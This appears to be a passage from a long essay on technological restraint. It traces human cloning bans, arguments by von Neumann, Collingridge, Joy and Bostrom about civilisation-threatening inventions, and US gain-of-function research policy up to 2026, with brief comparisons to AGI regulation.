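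In the United States, the issue of cloning children became inseparable from the issue of cloning embryos. Clinton's funding ban did not cover private clinics, and it was mostly symbolic because a 1995 law already barred federal money for creating human embryos for research. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003. The Senate never passed one because senators who opposed cloning children disagreed about cloning embryos. There is still no federal law against cloning a child, but the Food and Drug Administration has said since 1998 that anyone who wants to try needs its permission, and several states, including California, have their own bans.

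European governments acted faster. On 12 January 1998, six days after Seed's plan was broadcast on American radio, 19 countries signed a protocol of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The governments had finished drafting it the previous November, so Seed's plan did not prompt it. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, and it came into force in March 2001, after five ratifications. Time was therefore premature when it reported, a year after the signing, that the 19 countries had outlawed cloning.

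Britain and Germany did not sign the protocol, but they already had laws preventing human cloning, and were the only countries that did, according to Times Higher Education's *Seed plants an idea* (1998). Parliament had written the British law in 1990 with fertilised eggs in mind, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that it did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer. A higher court later disagreed, but by then Parliament had rushed through the Human Reproductive Cloning Act. Under the act, anyone who places such an embryo in a woman faces up to ten years in prison.

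A worldwide treaty looked achievable because hardly any government wanted cloned children, and the General Assembly began work on one in December 2001. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records how the effort failed. By 2003 there were two proposals. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research. On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Islamic countries, proposed postponing the debate for two years, and the motion passed 80 to 79. Most sponsors of the narrower treaty voted for the delay because they preferred no treaty to one that prohibited cloning for research.

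The Assembly gave up on a treaty in November 2004. On 8 March 2005 it adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Another 36 countries were absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), so fewer than half of the 191 members voted in favour. The non-binding declaration asks governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life, which leaves open whether every kind does.

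China, India, France and Britain voted against the declaration but said they opposed reproductive cloning, according to the United Nations press record of the debate. John Reid, the British health secretary, objected that a ban on research would deny treatments to patients, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Singapore's delegate said there was still unanimity on banning reproductive cloning, but that others had hijacked the effort. Governments could probably have agreed on a treaty banning only reproductive cloning if supporters of a total ban had accepted it.

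Laws on human cloning vary by country. Many countries have none, so a clinic that wanted to try cloning could move to one of them. No agency inspects fertility clinics for cloning as the IAEA inspects reactors, so the bans that exist rely mostly on the threat of punishment. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke his country's rules by creating gene-edited babies, and the authorities acted only after the news came out.

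### What scientists learned to do later

In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported that he had taken stem cells from cloned human embryos. His university found that he had used more than 2,000 human eggs and fabricated the results. According to The New Atlantis, his stem cells came from eggs that had started to develop without fertilisation, and he had pressed members of his laboratory to donate eggs.

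Other teams made cloned human embryos but could not get stem cells from them. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University succeeded. Among other improvements, they added caffeine, which kept the eggs from starting to develop too early. They did not attempt a pregnancy, and Mitalipov pointed out that years of similar work on monkeys had never produced a cloned monkey.

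The Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai soon overcame that obstacle. In January 2018 its scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two long-tailed macaques called Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. They had treated the embryos with substances that help switch on genes the donor cell had shut down. In 2019 they reported cloning a young gene-edited monkey, and in 2024 a rhesus macaque. For the rhesus, they replaced the cells that form the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo, because cloned placentas often fail.

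| Animal and source of the DNA | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Surviving young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult (1997) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetus (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult (2018) | 181 | 42 | 0 |
| Long-tailed macaque, young animal (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque, with a replaced placenta (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The five births of 2019 came from 65 surrogates, the same rate of one in 13 as for Dolly. If a human attempt had gone equally well, Seed's four couples, with one surrogate each, would have had a 27% chance of at least one child between them (1 − (12/13)^4). The attempt with adult monkey cells was more discouraging, because 22 of the 42 surrogates became pregnant but no infant lived more than a short time. The success rate in the last row is misleadingly high, because the scientists started with 113 embryos and transferred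 only 11.

Mu-ming Poo, a senior member of the Shanghai team, said in 2018 that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, had fallen, but that his group had no intention of cloning people. Grove's rule has applied to human cloning since about then, because a well-equipped team could probably clone a person, though only after many failed pregnancies.

Scientists still do research cloning, but fewer of them need it because, since 2007, they have been able to turn human skin cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells without using eggs. Clonell Therapeutics' *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026) shows that some people still think cloning can make money. The South Korean company plans to take cells from seven-day-old cloned embryos and claims these cells could treat 34 diseases, including cancer and Alzheimer's. It says it does not make cloned people. The only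 support for its medical claims is its own white paper.

### Restraint or lack of interest

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used cloning as a model for regulating AI in a speech in Lisbon in November 2024. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he argued that nobody thinks we must allow human cloning and leave biotechnology completely unregulated to have vaccines. In the same way, he said, people can have "tool AI", built for particular jobs such as curing diseases, without building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do virtually everything people can. He wanted governments to treat AGI as they treat cloning and biological weapons.

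The argument makes two claims, and cloning supports the first much better than the second. The first is that a society can forbid one application of a technology and keep the rest. Reproductive and research cloning use the same steps until someone places the embryo in a womb, and British law draws the line there. The ban on cloned children has not stopped stem cell research. The second claim is that people held back from something they would otherwise have done. Karpf largely agrees with Tegmark here, since he cites cloning to show that AGI is not inevitable either. But there are several other possible reasons why nobody has cloned a person.

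The most obvious reason is the danger to the child. When Seed made his announcement, Lori Andrews, a law professor in Chicago, said that the sheep experiments had shown a high risk of mutation and early death. No ethics board would approve a treatment with Dolly's record, and a clinic that tried it would risk lawsuits and its licence. A doctor who refuses for the child's sake is exercising restraint, but refusing because the procedure nearly always fails is ordinary prudence.

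Some people did want clones. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one group claimed to have 50 women ready to carry cloned embryos and the backing of a wealthy couple who hoped to clone their dead daughter. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never offered proof. Part of the demand rested on a misunderstanding, because a clone is an identical twin born later. Parents who wanted their daughter back would have had a different child with her DNA.

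Couples with fertility problems have usually had easier options than cloning. Since the early 1990s doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many men with very few sperm become fathers. Others can use donated eggs or sperm. Cloning therefore appeals mainly to people who produce no eggs or sperm and insist on a genetic tie to the child.

Moral disgust was strong in 1997, and it probably kept respectable scientists and investors away. The biotechnology industry opposed human cloning but also opposed legislation, fearing it would restrict other research. But disgust alone has often failed to stop reproductive technology. Many people thought IVF was repugnant too, and most of the objections faded after healthy babies were born and infertile couples kept asking for it.

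Governments had no strong reason to overrule these objections. A cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up and would be no better than other recruits. No country feared that a rival would clone people first, as the Americans had feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Tegmark himself said that spending on AI had exceeded the Manhattan Project's budget, adjusted for inflation; nobody ever spent anything close to that on cloning people.

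Cloning animals uses the same method as cloning humans would, but the moral objections are much weaker. Companies now clone dogs and cats for owners who miss their pets, typically for tens of thousands of dollars each, and polo breeders clone champion horses. Hwang's laboratory cloned the first dog in 2005, using 1,095 embryos and 123 surrogates, and the result held up when his fraud was investigated. That owners buy these clones and companies sell them despite the failures suggests that weak demand cannot be the whole reason humans have not been cloned, and that concern for mothers and children has helped prevent it.

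### Does cloning count as a resisted temptation?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has tried to find out when people turn down technologies that would have benefited them. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines such a case as one in which a person or organisation might have expected to gain substantial value from pursuing a technology, but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated. The values are rough estimates.

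| Technology | Who held back | Value given up | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local protests that became national movements |
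| Human challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for Covid-19 | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws some tentative lessons. Social norms are powerful when enforceable rules back them up, and scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. For example, after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Preventing people from using a technology also slows its improvement, because costs fall with practice. Opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite old disasters and scandals.

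Cloning fits the lessons about norms and scientists well. It differs on the last lesson, because there had been no disaster and governments passed most of their laws in response to Dolly, a cloned sheep. The lesson about practice applies only partly, because laboratories could keep improving the technique on animals while nobody used it on people.

AI Impacts says its biggest doubt about its own cases is who could have captured the benefits, and that doubt is much more serious for cloning. If 1,000 couples a year each paid $100,000, the market would be $100 million a year, a tenth of the low estimate for nuclear power and a ten-thousandth of the low estimate for geoengineering. The group does not list cloning by name, though its unexamined candidates include the "genetic engineering of humans". Cloning seems to meet the condition about concern for others, at least for some doctors and scientists,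 but it probably falls short on substantial value, so it is better evidence that people can forgo a technology of modest value than a very valuable one.

The group is also cautious about applying its lessons to AI. Many people have already built careers on AI, companies can capture its profits more easily than those of geoengineering, and a data centre training a powerful model may look much like any other. Norms that only reduce the number of attempts would be enough for cloning, because each failure harms one family, but they might not be if a single AI system could endanger everyone.

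The order of events has so far made restraint hard to observe. Most of the laws date from 1997 to 2005, and the first cloned monkeys to survive were born in 2017, so for two decades governments were forbidding something that nobody could do. Four kinds of evidence would help to separate restraint from lack of interest:

- **Safer cloning.** If cloning monkeys became about as reliable as IVF and clinics still refused paying customers, restraint would be the better explanation.
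- **Refused offers.** Fertility clinics and pet-cloning companies may have turned down people who wanted a cloned child. Records of how many asked, and how much they offered, would measure the temptation directly.
- **Countries without bans.** If capable clinics there receive serious requests and still do not try, the law explains less than demand, danger or professional norms do.
- **Demand among the likeliest customers.** Surveys could ask people who cannot produce eggs or sperm whether they would choose a safe clone over a donor, and what they would pay.

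## The general argument that some inventions could destroy civilisation, 1955–2019

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that people can seldom separate dangerous techniques from useful ones for long. He had advised Los Alamos and created a computer that played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb, and he sat on the Atomic Energy Commission. The cloning of children was a later exception to his argument, because governments could ban it and leave the rest of biology alone.

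### A planet without room to spare

Fortune magazine had asked eminent people to imagine America in 1980, and according to The Free Press most of them expected a fabulous future. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann described a crisis instead. He argued that people had mostly used faster machines to do larger jobs in the same time, rather than to finish the same job sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. The effects of technology therefore spread over ever wider areas, and for two centuries the world had absorbed the strain by opening new territory and forming larger states. By 1955 the effects could reach the whole earth, so there was no room left to expand.

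He saw the danger in powerful techniques generally, not just the bomb. He argued that any such technique can serve any purpose, and that the more useful it is, the more it can upset relations between countries. In one of his examples, people might melt polar ice by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over it, for roughly what it had cost to build the railways. The same knowledge would allow one country to make war on another by changing its weather.

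Von Neumann called banning single technologies a "pseudosolution". Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints his reasons with a blogger's comments. The sciences are so entangled, he argued, that a lasting ban on one danger would eventually mean stopping all technical progress. Attempts to keep military science separate from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time. A country also gains most from breaking a ban when the forbidden technique has military uses, so somebody would have to enforce the ban everywhere. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only in a world that had already settled its quarrels. He also could not imagine an industrial civilisation accepting such restraint before a disaster.

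John von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that people's revulsion at the last one would survive a serious crisis. The only safeguard he saw left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". In his essay's closing lines, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he declined to offer a recipe and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

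John von Neumann was too pessimistic about bans. The bans on cloning children have held so far, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years without a world government. His argument fits biological weapons much better, as the secret Soviet programme showed. Some of his forecasts also failed. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be intervening in the climate. He had warned that most first guesses about the effects of a new technology are wrong.

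### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why people often cannot correct a wrong guess later. While a technology is new, people could change or stop it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

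Leaded petrol is a good example of a technology that was controlled late. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. It is a poorer example of a danger that was unknown at first, because doctors warned about lead poisoning within a few years. People sometimes say that nobody could have known about a danger when in fact the people with power did not want to find out.

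Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could easily alter or abandon, and to keep alternatives available, because he had little faith in better forecasting. The American gene-splicing rules, which loosened as evidence arrived, came close to this approach. But it works only if people can survive the first mistake.

### Joy's warning about private hands

In the Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) worried that people might not get a second try with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Nanotechnology means building things atom by atom or molecule by molecule. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

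Joy saw two differences between the new technologies and the bomb. The first was that far more people could use them. Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material and large plants, but Joy argued that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use the new technologies, so individuals and small groups could do what only states had done before. He called this danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction. The second difference was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe or a tiny robot might copy itself, and forty doublings turn one copy into about a trillion.

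He proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists would stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, and took President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a model. He also wanted scientists to act early. *Manifest Technology* quotes his regret that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began "roughly 15 years too late".

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable, and he recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Seed had said much the same about cloning, but Kurzweil had a better case. Medicine and industry have many separate motives for improving genetic tools, so one group's refusal would do little to stop their development. However, guidelines bind only people who accept them, and Joy feared those who would not. Nobody has yet built the self-replicating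 robots he described. His warning about genetics has held up better, because genetic tools have become much cheaper and easier to use.

### Why more hands mean more mistakes

Widespread access to powerful technology is dangerous even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper. Ord saw an example of it in the failure of Szilard's pact in 1939.

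Suppose that ten groups could each publish a dangerous discovery, that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With fifty groups it is 92%. To bring the risk for ten groups down to 5%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

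If the groups decide together and publish only when at least six of the ten are in favour, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about three in a million. This assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty calculation, a vote will not help.

The philosophers therefore recommend a principle of conformity. Someone who could act alone should consider that others in the same position have chosen not to, and should usually defer to the group. However, the majority may be wrong. In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive published an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government had gone to court to prevent it. The article's writer, Howard Morland, thought that secrecy let the weapons establishment escape public scrutiny. He may have been right about the secrecy, but he was also making an irreversible choice for everyone.

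The same calculation applies to agreements that need unanimous consent. If ten governments can each veto a good treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the treaty fails 40% of the time.

### Bostrom's urn

According to the EA Forum, a speech that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords after Hiroshima contains an early version of the idea that technology might destroy its makers. Bostrom later defined the idea and classified the ways it might happen.

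Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. To illustrate a black ball, he imagines that Szilard had found in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, fissile material turned out to be hard to make, but no one knew that in advance.

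The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The population threshold is now about 1.2 billion people. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features:

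- States cannot watch their people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

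Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks only that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. If one person in a million belonged to that group, there would be about 8,000 of them today, and a few hundred destroyed cities would devastate civilisation. If the weapon were a microbe that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough, even if the work took it a year.
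- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. Suppose that submarines were easy to track and nobody could detect missile launches. Whichever superpower struck first might then escape retaliation, and each would fear that the other was about to strike.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Very many people each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
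- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk that even careful and cooperative people would miss. A physics experiment might start a process that turned the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake.

Bostrom thinks Teller's fear that a bomb would ignite the air is only partly a Type 0 case. If the calculations had shown a 1% risk, the project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would build a bomb first, and rivalry as much as bad luck would have caused any disaster. The remedies would differ too, because more careful physics cannot remove a motive to race.

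### Four ways to respond

Bostrom considers four kinds of response: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks a permanent halt would itself be a catastrophe.

Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little against easy mass destruction. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one malicious person or a million, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people would prevent devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that halving would help is between 0.3/6 and 0.3/3, or the 5% to 10%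 that Bostrom suggests. He is more hopeful about Type 2a, where making a few governments less hostile to each other would help a great deal.

Preventive policing would have to stop nearly everyone who tried to use such an invention for mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to officers, who could send the police or a drone. At $140 a person each year, the system would have cost about $1.1 trillion in 2019, or roughly 1% of the world economy. He deliberately gave the tag a sinister name, "freedom tag", to remind readers how a government could use it.

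Global governance would have to settle disputes between states that policing cannot. In the case of the safe first strike, an international body might dismantle every nuclear weapon and inspect for new ones, or keep an arsenal of its own. Such a body would resemble the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, with the power to punish that Baruch wanted and Stalin would not accept. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could also fill this role. Bostrom thinks most vulnerabilities would need policing, governance or both, and that neither could be built quickly after someone had drawn a black ball.

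### When the safeguard is the danger

A government that could see everything could also prevent any rebellion. If a bad ideology captured a world government, people would have no other country to flee to and perhaps no example of a better system. Bostrom concedes both points and says that he has not weighed them against the benefits. As a partial reply, he suggests that states could build the system in advance, leave most of it switched off, and require several independent bodies to approve its use. He adds that a system designed carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one that a frightened government builds hastily after losing a city.

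The case for the panopticon depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that it would remove a 5% chance of devastation this century, and that the chance of a tyrant capturing it is 0.1% a year. By the repeated-risk formula, the chance of capture over the century is about 10%. If permanent tyranny were half as bad as devastation, the expected benefit and harm would roughly cancel. These figures are illustrative, but nobody has much better ones. Someone who thinks a black ball unlikely should reject the panopticon.

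Soviet history is another reason to doubt the case for surveillance. The Soviet Union watched its people closely, and the KGB used its power to help hide the biological weapons programme. Domestic surveillance does not restrain a government that is itself the danger. Bostrom accepts that it might make conflicts between states worse. Oppression could also make more people want to destroy their society. The case for surveillance is therefore much weaker than the case for inspectors who monitor states.

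### Defence, delay and the limits of the urn

The world would not need such drastic measures if defence kept up with attack. Kurzweil has pointed to computer viruses, which copy themselves and do great damage but have not brought down the internet, because programmers keep writing defences. Bostrom allows for this, since a vulnerability closes once people can affordably stop the harm. But he doubts that a defence will always exist, and nuclear weapons may be a case where none does. Von Neumann had said earlier that in nuclear warfare a minor invention might decide the outcome before anyone could devise a countermeasure. The comparison with computer viruses is also limited, because people cannot be restored from a copy as damaged files can. Whether defence can keep up probably varies by technology, which is a reason to study each one before concluding that the world is vulnerable.

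People also die when useful research is delayed. Bostrom uses the term "bleeding world" for the idea that people already lose so much to ageing, disease and avoidable suffering that a pause could be worse than the risk. Suppose that a line of research would save 500,000 lives a year, and that postponing it by one year would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing 1.2 billion people. The delay saves lives on average only if it lowers that chance by more than about one in 2,400 (500,000 divided by 1.2 billion). That is a small reduction if the danger is real. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and a campaigner could use the same calculation to block almost any research by imagining a large enough disaster. Anyone arguing for delay needs to explain specifically how the research could cause the harm and give a reason to think that waiting would help.

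People choose which inventions to work on, but the urn metaphor suggests that inventions arrive by chance. The hydrogen bomb took a presidential order, and human cloning has not happened although the basic method has been public since 1997. Bostrom agrees that the metaphor needs changing, and suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour and tying some together with elastic so that pulling out one brings others. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching for "gold and glory, and citations". With these changes, the urn represents competition more than luck. The original metaphor still fits a discovery so simple that publishing it is enough to arm people, because then nobody has to decide to build anything.

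### Banning, slowing and reordering

If people can influence which inventions arrive, they have options between a total ban and no control. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he first stated in 2002, is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the defence exists before the weapon or soon after it.

| | What it changes | A past example | What it requires | When it fails |
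|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning | Whether anyone develops the technology | Biological weapons, 1972 | A lasting agreement and a way to catch cheats | One capable party breaks it in secret |
| Slowing | When the technology arrives | The gene-splicing pause of 1974 | A temporary agreement and a use for the time | People learn nothing while they wait |
| Reordering | Which technology arrives first | Weakened bacteria before the riskier gene-splicing experiments | Knowing which work is protective | Attack keeps its advantage over defence |

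Changing the order in which technologies arrive makes sense even to someone who believes, as Kurzweil does, that people will eventually develop every possible technology. Suppose that a new weapon brings a 1% risk of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. If the defence takes 24 months, the total risk is about 21%. If researchers start on it early and have it ready in 12, the risk falls to about 11%. Bostrom uses the importance of timing to answer the excuse that "if I don't develop it, somebody else will". If a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery came, it would be wasted, and that alone would be reason to stop.

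One example he gives is the use of lasers to separate uranium isotopes. This might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant that inspectors would find harder to detect. Slowing this work would therefore sacrifice little benefit. He would speed up work on better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to find secret weapons programmes.

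Few choices are that clear. Von Neumann's difficulty applies here, because studying a dangerous virus may produce both a vaccine and a better weapon. Collingridge's applies too, because people have to choose the protective technology while they still know little about it. Bostrom cites Collingridge when he calls this task difficult. Researchers also have reasons to describe their own work as protective.

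Bostrom's more modest suggestions avoid some of this because they control access without depending on predictions of what research will find. They include tracking important laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous microbes, and raising safety standards everywhere so that nobody can move to a country with looser rules. He expects these measures to gain a few years, while only trained specialists in certain laboratories can do the dangerous work. Once amateurs can do it with ordinary equipment, screening laboratory staff will miss most of the people who could cause harm.

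## Gene editing, engineered pathogens and mirror life, 2011 to today

Rules for a few specialised laboratories protect people only while the dangerous work stays in those laboratories, and biology has become cheaper and easier. Sequencing a human genome cost nearly $100 million in 2001 and now costs under $1,000. Laboratories order custom DNA online, and since 2012 CRISPR has made gene editing quick and cheap. Governments and scientists have tried to keep control by putting conditions on research money, banning the editing of embryos that will become children, and checking DNA orders.

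### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 340 of the roughly 570 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund both studies. The teams submitted their papers to the journals Science and Nature.

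The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals were willing to wait if the government found a way to give the full results to health officials and scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

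The government never found a workable way to share the details selectively. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of 22 people, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing everything. The board then read revised manuscripts and heard new evidence, some of it showing that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. On 30 March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

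Gregory Breit's committee had more success withholding fission papers in 1940, because it could circulate them among approved physicists. But the larger difficulty in 2012 was that by the time the board first met, the viruses already existed, reviewers had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. American officials have since concentrated on the point when scientists apply for funding.

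### Rules on research money

In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review seven types of experiment on 15 listed microbes and toxins. In the summer of 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, the agency disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Prompted by these lapses, the White House stopped new funding that October for "gain-of-function" studies that could be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH told 18 projects to stop and later let some of them resume.

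NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a committee at the health department began to review such proposals before funding. Only a handful reached the committee in the following years, because the funding agency decided which ones to refer. NIH judged that the rules did not cover a grant supporting bat coronavirus research in Wuhan. After Covid-19 emerged there, the decision became a political scandal, although nobody has established where the virus came from.

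The Biden administration wrote broader rules, due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also stopped federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until then. In the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump accused his predecessor of allowing dangerous work with too little oversight. On 18 June NIH gave the institutions it funds until 30 June to review all their projects and report any dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Elliott (2025). *Science* reported in July that NIH had suspended dozens of studies.

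The replacement came almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct microbe.

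| Start | Research affected | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven types of experiment on 15 listed microbes and toxins | Institutions and funders weigh the risks |
| 2014 | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals | No new federal money until the pause ends |
| 2017 | Work expected to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | A health department committee reviews it before funding |
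| 2026 | Any microbe or toxin, if one of seven outcomes could do serious harm | No federal money; borderline projects go to a new review body |

Scientists who apply for funding must now state in writing whether their work qualifies. The new review body has about 90 days to judge a borderline project, and it may audit up to a quarter of the applications from scientists who answered no. A scientist who finds that a project has become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, a university can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

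In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. However, it prohibits only federal funding, and the government admits in a footnote that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Universities with federal grants must report their privately funded projects of this kind, but companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

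Officials dropped the old list of microbes because no list can anticipate every danger, but the new wording is vague. Laboratories routinely change which species a virus infects, for instance to study a human disease in mice, so nearly every case depends on the phrase about serious harm to society. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). With five years of funding at stake, many universities will probably avoid borderline research, including work that the review body would have approved.

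Agencies had until 18 October to set up that body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own reviewers. The suspension ordered in 2025 stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Does this research prevent pandemics or start them?

Supporters of the research say it helps health officials know what to look for. H5N1 has infected American dairy cattle since 2024, and laboratories check samples for genetic changes linked to spread in mammals, including some that the ferret studies helped identify. Supporters also expect the research to help with vaccines and drugs. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

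Opponents answer that a change that matters in one strain may not in another, and that scientists can learn much of the same from patient samples, weakened viruses or single viral proteins. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

The two sides also differ enormously about the chance that a laboratory accident will cause a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby took the infection rate that Klotz and Sylvester had used, 0.2% per laboratory per year, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would set off a pandemic. They got a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had better equipment and vaccinated,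 highly trained staff. After accounting for these protections, he expected less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

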